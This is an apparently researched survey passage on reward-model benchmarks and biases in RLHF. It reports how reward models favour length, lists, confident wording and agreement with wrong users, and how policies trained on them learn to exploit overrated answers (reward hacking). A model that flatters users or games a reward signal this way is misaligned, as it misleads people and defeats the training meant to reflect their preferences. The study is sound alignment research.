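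## How accurate are reward models, and does accuracy predict usefulness?

The usual test of a reward model takes preference pairs from outside its training data and counts how often the chosen answer gets the higher score. For $N$ pairs, the pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_i, y_i^{c}) > r(x_i, y_i^{r})\,\right]$$

where $y^c$ is the chosen answer, $y^r$ is the rejected one, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

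Developers mostly want to know how good a policy the reward model will produce. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains why they rarely measure this directly. Training a policy is expensive and noisy, and the result depends on many choices unrelated to the reward model. Human approval is also the standard for both training the reward model and evaluating the policy, so raters will probably overlook the same faults in both. Measuring accuracy takes far less compute. The benchmark described below takes about eight minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while each reinforcement-learning run by the benchmark's creators used 16 GPUs for two days.

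Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores. A model that gives the two basil answers 2.1 and 0.4 gets the same credit as one that gives them 0.41 and 0.40. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. If a strong language model wrote all the chosen answers and a weak one wrote all the rejected ones, a reward model could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. If each label is one person's choice, disagreement between raters limits how accurate any model can be.

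### RewardBench and its successor

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench*, in 2024. It contains pairs of answers in four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), and the rejected answer often has a checkable fault such as a bug or a false statement. Later models scored above 90 per cent, but when Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models for the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently come with better results on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

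*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduced a harder test. About 70 per cent of its prompts are unreleased messages that people sent to chatbots, whereas the first version reused prompts from existing tests. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates good answers from bad |
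|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Bad answers contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Bad answers break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | Bad answers reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Bad answers comply with a request that the model should decline |
| Focus | 495 | Bad answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so they miss the point |
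| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally correct |

The labels vary in quality. Programs checked the instruction-following answers, and the researchers checked every maths item by hand. For factuality they relied on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and discarded the roughly 30 per cent of items on which the two disagreed. The answers come from 20 models, partly because reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own backbone, the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues found this bias when they had reward models with different backbones rank the same answers, written by eight models in response to 977 prompts.

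A reward model that chooses at random scores 50 per cent on pairs and 25 per cent when picking the good answer from four. The second format is also harder for a good model. If the scores of good and bad answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a model that ranks 93 per cent of pairs correctly would pick the good answer from four about 84 per cent of the time.

The Ties domain is scored differently. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", part of the credit depends on scoring every correct colour above every wrong answer. With seven correct answers and three wrong ones, a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of doing this. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. This second part tests whether a model gives very different scores to equally good answers, which the Bradley-Terry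 loss does little to prevent.

### Scores by domain

The table gives percentages from Malik and colleagues for four scalar reward models and three language models prompted as judges.

| Domain | INF-ORM 70B | Skywork Gemma 27B | Skywork Llama 8B v0.2 | ArmoRM 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | Claude Opus 4 (judge) | GPT-4o (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.1 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 82.7 | 56.8 |
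| Instructions | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 41.9 | 55.3 | 41.9 | 33.1 |
| Maths | 69.9 | 70.5 | 60.1 | 66.1 | 81.1 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| Safety | 96.4 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Focus | 90.3 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 72.9 |
| Ties | 86.2 | 82.6 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Average | 76.5 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 66.5 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 64.9 |

Leading models score about 20 points lower here than on the first RewardBench. The smaller Skywork model, for example, fell from 93.1 to 71.7. By the arithmetic above, the change from two answers to four would account for about nine of those 21 points, and harder material would account for the rest.

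Safety and Focus are nearly solved, but most models choose the answer that follows a precise instruction only about 40 per cent of the time. The precise-instruction test has 160 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and most of the differences in that row could be due to chance. The average gives every domain equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

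Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models. The Skywork preference data helped most with focus and safety, and a dataset from Ai2's Tulu project helped most with factuality. For maths, the backbone mattered more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B reached 71.6 per cent, while the best one built on Llama 3.1 70B reached 69.9 per cent.

### Subtle errors and changes of style

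*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can detect small errors when the style of the answers is uninformative or misleading. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. It scored a longer version of the incorrect answer 4.66.

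Every answer has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the three "normal" ones, the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones, the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

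Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader at the time, scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones. It scored 28.4 per cent on hard maths and 30.7 per cent on hard code, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so its errors there were systematic. Its average across the three difficulty levels, 70.1 per cent, does not show this. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong, for an average of 50 per cent.

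### The standings in late 2026

The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model has 8 billion parameters and was also trained on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It scored 97.8 on RewardBench, 86.5 on RewardBench 2 and 96.0 on RM-Bench. Another model in the series, built on the newer Qwen3 8B, scored only 82.6 on RM-Bench.

Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, suspected that some of the first model's lead came from overlap between the benchmarks and its training data, which Skywork had not released. Wang, who led the HelpSteer2-Preference study, tested this on 154 multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench, whose prompts end with an unusual instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. When the instruction and the repeated letters were removed, which does not change the correct answer, the model's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 66.9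 per cent. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. One of them, which had the same backbone but lacked the relabelled pairs, then scored higher than the first model, at 70.1 per cent.

That result casts some doubt on the benefit of the relabelled pairs, but 154 questions is a small sample, and the test does not prove that the training data contained benchmark items. RewardBench 2 came out only weeks before the Skywork report, so its items had less chance of getting into the training data than those of the older benchmarks.

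*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) contains a newer comparison. Its model, DRM-Multi-8B, produces a distribution of scores and averages it. The table adds PPE Preference, which tests agreement with people's actual choices.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 72.2 | 64.2 |
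| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 65.9 | 52.3 |
| DRM-Multi-8B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 64.9 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 64.7 | 74.5 | 67.3 |

A reward model's ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for second place on RewardBench 2 but barely beats guessing on PPE Preference. Across the models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 comparison, scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.03. A high score on RewardBench 2 is weak evidence that a reward model agrees with ordinary users about which answer is more helpful.

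Both judges in the table date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how well current language models would do as judges. Starling-RM-34B, the leader when RewardBench launched, scores 45.5 on RewardBench 2 in the same comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds RewardBench 2 results for 188 models, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses only 1,263 of RewardBench 2's 1,865 cases because it leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 other cases for tuning. ArmoRM's JudgeBench score is 59.7 in the Skywork report but 53.2 in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

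### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in use. For best-of-n selection, they used a single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the answers it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

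The correlation is this high partly because of the study's design. The reward models ranged from poor to good, and a wide range makes correlations larger. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones wrote so many correct answers that choosing among the answers mattered less. Most of the seven tests have right answers, so the result is better evidence about finding correct answers than about judging helpfulness in open conversation.

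Reinforcement learning produced different results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same policy. That policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table shows five of the runs. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests from the last column, so their figures are not comparable.

| Reward model's backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
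|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, for a deliberately poor model | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark could identify very bad reward models. But a higher score made no clear difference among the nine reward models whose backbone and training prompts both matched the policy's. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, and the resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

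The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and picked the best answers, yet training with it hardly improved the policy. Its backbone came from a different lineage than the policy, though a closely related one, since Ai2 and Meta had each trained their chat models from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Two similar reward models did almost as badly, and lowering the KL penalty didn't help. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the model itself.

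The policy and reward model don't seem to need the same lineage in every setting. Wang, He and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy separately with two reward models built on Llama 3. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM and to 73.6 with FsfairX. They measured chat quality while Malik and colleagues mostly measured skills, which may explain why their results differ. Here too, the less accurate reward model produced the better policy, with FsfairX scoring 62.9 on RewardBench 2 and ArmoRM scoring 66.5.

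RM-Bench may predict policy performance better than the first RewardBench did. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But the comparison covered only four reward models, and the 0.55 falls just short of statistical significance.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

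Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and policies in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on one backbone, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

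$$\text{share achieved} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are the one optimised for the proxy and the one optimised for the gold reward. If optimising for the gold reward raises the average from 1 to 3 and optimising for the proxy raises it to 2.5, the share is 0.75.

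Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for about 57 per cent of the variation in the first case and 41 per cent in the second. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. These proxies differed only in their label errors. Reward models from different developers also differ in backbone and data, so accuracy may predict even less about them.

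Accuracy predicts usefulness somewhat better when the test answers are chosen well. With five answers per prompt instead of two, the rank correlation for PPO rose from 0.64 to 0.67. The most informative pairs for best-of-n combined a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO combined one of the best answers with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further and the reward model then compares mostly good answers. Drawing the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction.

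### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified a property that accuracy leaves out entirely. Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers that a particular policy tends to write. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

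$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

Suppose a policy gives four basil answers, A to D, and A is the best and D the worst. It writes A, B and C 33 per cent of the time each, and D 1 per cent of the time. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Policy's probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.33 | 2 | 2.95 |
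| C | 0.33 | 1 | 2.9 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Both models rank all six pairs correctly, so both have perfect accuracy, and best-of-n selection would give the same results with either. Both also give rewards from 0 to 3. But the reward variance is 0.70 under Model 1 and 0.09 under Model 2, because nearly all of Model 2's range lies between the other answers and one that the policy rarely writes.

The simplest kind of policy stores one adjustable number for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Ignoring the KL penalty, a training step changes each number in proportion to

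$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. For answer A this is $0.33 \times (3 - 1.98) = 0.34$ under Model 1 and $0.33 \times (3 - 2.92) = 0.03$ under Model 2. After one step of size 1, the policy writes A 44 per cent of the time under Model 1, but only 34 per cent of the time under Model 2.

Razin and colleagues proved that this slowness is general. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast, provided the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to a truly good answer. The second proof covers only the simple kind of policy in the example, and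 both assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

They then tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved its scores closer together. They first put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying a model's scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold.

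The sixth model had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, 0.11, and training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the six models, the improvement in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative sign is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues do not suggest that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

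For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training on the learned model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. ArmoRM's scores are unusually close together, which may also be why it produced a weaker policy than FsfairX in the *Diffusion Reward Models* experiment, although nobody tested that explanation.

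Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy in the basil example wrote D half the time and the other three answers equally often, the variance would be 1.33 under Model 1 and 2.18 under Model 2, and Model 2 would get rid of the bad answer faster. Razin and colleagues proved that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. They also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ran from 65.4 to 90.9, and none was best for every policy. The least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but without a matching rise in the gold reward.

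## Which surface features does the score reward by mistake?

RM-Bench showed that a more elaborate style can make a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one. To find out which features have this effect, researchers have to change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five public reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and two on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Ai2's RewardBench 2 project, and the fifth is a 2023 model built on the older DeBERTa. The paper reports RewardBench 2 scores between 69.8 and 89.4 per cent for the four newer models and 26.4 per cent for the DeBERTa model, which is about the same as guessing. Most of the tests use questions with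 a known right answer, so a change in wording can't change which answer deserves the higher score.

### Length

For the length test, a language model solved each of a set of grade-school maths problems many times. The researchers kept one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the result. A reward model with no length bias would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

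| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when their lengths are similar, so its 83.7 per cent comes almost entirely from length. The newer models instead favour shorter answers. Fein and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Giving a padded solution a lower score is reasonable, since few people want 477 words on a school problem, but scoring it below a wrong answer is a mistake.

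On RewardBench 2, however, all four newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of this probably reflects differences between prompts, because some questions need longer answers and scores under different prompts don't share a scale. Fein and colleagues also had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between score and length within each prompt. For the newer models, the average was between −0.06 and 0.13 on general instructions and between −0.02 and 0.03 on maths, compared with 0.17 and 0.30 for DeBERTa. These within-prompt figures are the relevant ones for best-of-n selection, which compares answers to the same prompt.

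Length bias used to be much stronger. *A Long Way to Go* examined how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers when 7-billion-parameter policies were trained on three kinds of question. It sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the rise in reward within each bin. These within-bin gains made up only 2 per cent of the total for general questions, 27 per cent for conversation and 53 per cent for technical questions. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

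They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting policy in 56, 64 and 59 per cent of comparisons on the three kinds of question, almost the same as the 58, 63 and 58 per cent for policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were prompted language models that may have favoured long answers, but this can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48 per cent of comparisons on general questions and 52 per cent on conversation, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policies.

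### How much credit does length deserve?

Longer answers often contain more information. The better basil answer explains how to test the soil, and would be shorter but less useful without that advice. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that developers tell annotators to choose the more informative answer, which usually takes more words. Fein and colleagues cite work that separates how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. Some correlation between score and length is therefore justified, and a developer who forced it to zero would discard useful evidence.

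For this reason, Fein and colleagues ask only that extra words alone not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, rather than that its scores ignore length. This standard works well for maths, but it is hard to apply to open-ended requests, where nobody can check whether two answers of different lengths are equally good.

Length bias can also be measured by splitting a benchmark by whether the better answer is longer or shorter. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) does this with RewardBench. FsfairX picked the better answer in 95.1 per cent of pairs when that answer was longer and 77.9 per cent when it was shorter. GRM-Gemma2-2B and INF-ORM 70B had gaps of about one percentage point or less, so a large length bias is avoidable.

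All three models did 7 to 20 points worse on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks than on pairs where it had more. The two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from difficulty. In one example about why leaves change colour, FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to a short, correct one.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

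Features such as lists have no right answer to check against, so the natural standard is what people prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to contain more of a given feature. They then had it rewrite the result without the feature, so that the model had rewritten both versions in each pair. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the version that each of four reward models, trained on Skywork's preference data, scored higher.

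The reward models disagreed with the human majority on lists only about 15 per cent of the time, so people mostly shared the models' preference for lists in these pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. One vague answer in the study lists several benefits of exercise without explaining any of them, while its specific counterpart explains how exercise reduces visceral fat. The vagueness test used mostly questions about language-processing research, where readers have good reason to want specifics, so the models might disagree with people less often on casual questions.

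### Confidence

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of expressed confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. They argue that a capable reward model should rank four versions in this order: a plain correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. A wrong answer is less harmful if the reader knows it may be wrong.

Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork's Llama model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73.5 per cent of the time. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 0.7 per cent of the time. By contrast, on one set of general-knowledge questions, the Ai2 model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer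 above the plain version 62.6 per cent of the time.

The newer reward models' preference between plain and hedged wording mostly didn't depend on whether they could identify the right answer, though a model could reasonably prefer hedged wording when it can't. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, Skywork's Llama model preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 99.7 per cent of the questions it otherwise got right and 98.6 per cent of those it got wrong.

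In a second test, the researchers labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and measured whether the reward model gave higher scores to higher confidence on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, the best of the five, and almost zero for DeBERTa.

The preference data may encourage this bias, since raters of Anthropic's conversations tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty. They may have had good reason, because people who hedge are often less likely to be right. But a reward model that learns to penalize hedged wording will also penalize answers that express doubt honestly.

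### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, by adding to each question a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so an ideal model would still choose the correct answer whether the user's suggestion was right or wrong.

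| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The DeBERTa model preferred the user's answer about 60 per cent of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong. The larger Skywork models made much more use of their knowledge, but a wrong suggestion still changed their choice on about a quarter to a third of questions. Wrong suggestions swayed Skywork's Llama model on 51 per cent of maths questions but only 11.7 per cent of general-knowledge questions.

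The Ai2 model's results show why developers should measure agreement both with users who are right and with users who are wrong. It had the best score when users were right, but it also sided with them more than half the time when they were wrong. Fein and colleagues found that their proposed correction for length and hedging doesn't work reliably here, because reducing agreement with users who are wrong also tends to reduce agreement with those who are right.

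Bharadwaj and colleagues tested sycophancy with questions of opinion rather than fact, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Their reward models scored the more agreeable reply higher about as often as people preferred it, though not always in the same pairs. A reward model that copied human raters perfectly would therefore still reward some flattery.

### The order of the options

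If a question lists several options, their order can affect a scalar reward model's score. The model scores each answer separately, so it can't have the bias towards the first answer that a generative judge can have when comparing two.

Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and measured accuracy at each position. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 15 to 28 percentage points for DeBERTa, depending on the dataset, and 0.8 to 7.6 points for Skywork's Llama model.

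Another test used questions that list the options in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the four newer models were generally more accurate when it came first. For Skywork's Llama model, the accuracy gap was 24.3 points on maths but zero on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so this bias may matter little for most conversations, though it could matter more when a user asks an assistant to choose from a list.

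### The style of particular language models

Malik and colleagues had already found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own backbone. Fein and colleagues looked for a broader preference for the style of any language model. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, they first calculated $s_m(y \mid x)$, the log probability that language model $m$ gives the answer, divided by its length in bytes. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other language models:

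$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y \mid x)$$

The subtraction matters because all language models give high probability to common phrases. A positive difference means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. Fein and colleagues calculated this difference for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and correlated it with each reward model's scores.

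The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of scores. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models.

The backbone doesn't fully explain these preferences. The smallest Skywork model gave slightly lower scores to text typical of the Qwen3 model it was built on (−0.05), but it had the strongest preference for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. This test is weaker evidence of a fault than the others because it doesn't hold quality constant. Text that resembles Qwen2.5-7B's may often be better than text that resembles Llama 2's, which would justify some of the correlation.

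### Rewording

A reward model should also keep the same ranking when both answers change in wording but not in meaning. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench pairs and tested seven scalar reward models and three generative judges. Some changes had little effect. Extra spaces around punctuation, for example, lowered the scalar models' accuracy by at most about two points.

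Paraphrasing had a larger effect. When a language model paraphrased the prompt and both answers, six of the scalar models lost 8 to 16 points each. Skywork's earlier Llama model fell from 91 to 75 per cent. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because a paraphrase can drop a detail from a good answer or tidy up a clumsy one. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

In RewardBench's maths pairs, every correct solution gives its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one gives it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95 to 73 per cent. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter model, was unaffected. In another test, they added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the faulty one. The comments didn't affect how the programs ran, but six of the seven scalar models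 then preferred the faulty program more often than the correct one.

Rewording also changed which model was most accurate. The scalar model that ranked first on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

### Why comparisons produce these biases

A preference label records which answer a person chose but not why. If good answers are usually longer, length helps predict the label, and length is much easier to detect than good advice.

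Suppose that a reward model has two clues about which of two answers is better. Its reading of the content points to the better answer 60 per cent of the time, and the longer answer is the better one 70 per cent of the time. If the two clues make mistakes independently, then when they disagree, the odds in favour of the longer answer are

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 1.56$$

The longer answer is therefore better in 61 per cent of those cases, so the most accurate model would always choose it. This is the best use of the model's clues, not a failure of training. The preference causes errors when length and quality no longer go together, as in padded answers. If the model judged content correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would do best to follow content whenever the two clues disagreed. This may partly explain why more capable reward models tend to have weaker biases.

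*A Long Way to Go* found that reward models tend to favour longer answers. On general questions, always choosing the longer answer matched the label 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for the trained reward model. Length alone thus gave about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the share was similar for the other two datasets. The model's most confident predictions mostly followed length, including the ones it got wrong. Imbalance in the labels doesn't fully explain this preference. In the conversation data, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 after the researchers balanced the pairs so that the chosen answers were not longer overall.

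A reward model can also turn a mild preference in its training labels into a nearly constant one. In a sample of Skywork's training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had a list or similar structure, raters chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. If two answers differ in nothing else, a model that has learned this gap will always score the structured answer higher, even though about a third of raters would not choose it. Across the five features they studied, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and −0.12 with people's.

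Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can fit the same preferences, so the data may not show whether a feature matters in itself or only accompanies something that does. More data of the same kind may not help. If the correct solution in every pair has a box around its result and the incorrect one doesn't, adding more such pairs won't show whether correctness or the box was preferred. Surface features also tend to occur together. Answers with more headings and lists are often longer, so a model can appear to reward one of these features when it is responding to another.

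All these tests require a researcher to think of the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for unknown features. A language model proposes explanations for a reward model's choices on 50 pairs. The researchers keep an explanation only if people disagreed with the choice and changing the proposed feature in either direction changes the scores as predicted.

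## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

A reward model's biases matter more once a policy trains on its scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

This is the penalised reward from the first section, averaged over prompts and the policy's own answers, where $\rho$ is again the starting model. People's preferences enter the objective only through $r$, so an extra point of reward counts the same whether or not the answer deserves it.

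### Why training finds the errors

Suppose the starting model writes basil answers A and B about half the time each. Once in a thousand attempts, it writes answer C, which has thirty headings and never explains what to do about the plant. The reward model's training data contained nothing like C, and it gives C a score of 3.5, compared with 2.1 for A. The formula for the best policy implies that the policy would write C about 2,400 times as often as A if $\beta$ were 0.1, but only once for every 30 times it wrote A if $\beta$ were 0.5.

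A reward model scores some answers too high and others too low, and training mainly amplifies the first kind of error. The policy learns to write overrated bad answers more often, whereas it writes underrated good answers less often, so errors of the second kind have little further effect. The policy's answers also grow less like the ones that raters compared, so the scores rest on less and less evidence. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of such unfamiliar answers.

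Even random errors make a high score misleading. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy reward that equals the gold reward (the true quality) plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, an answer with proxy reward $s$ has an average gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

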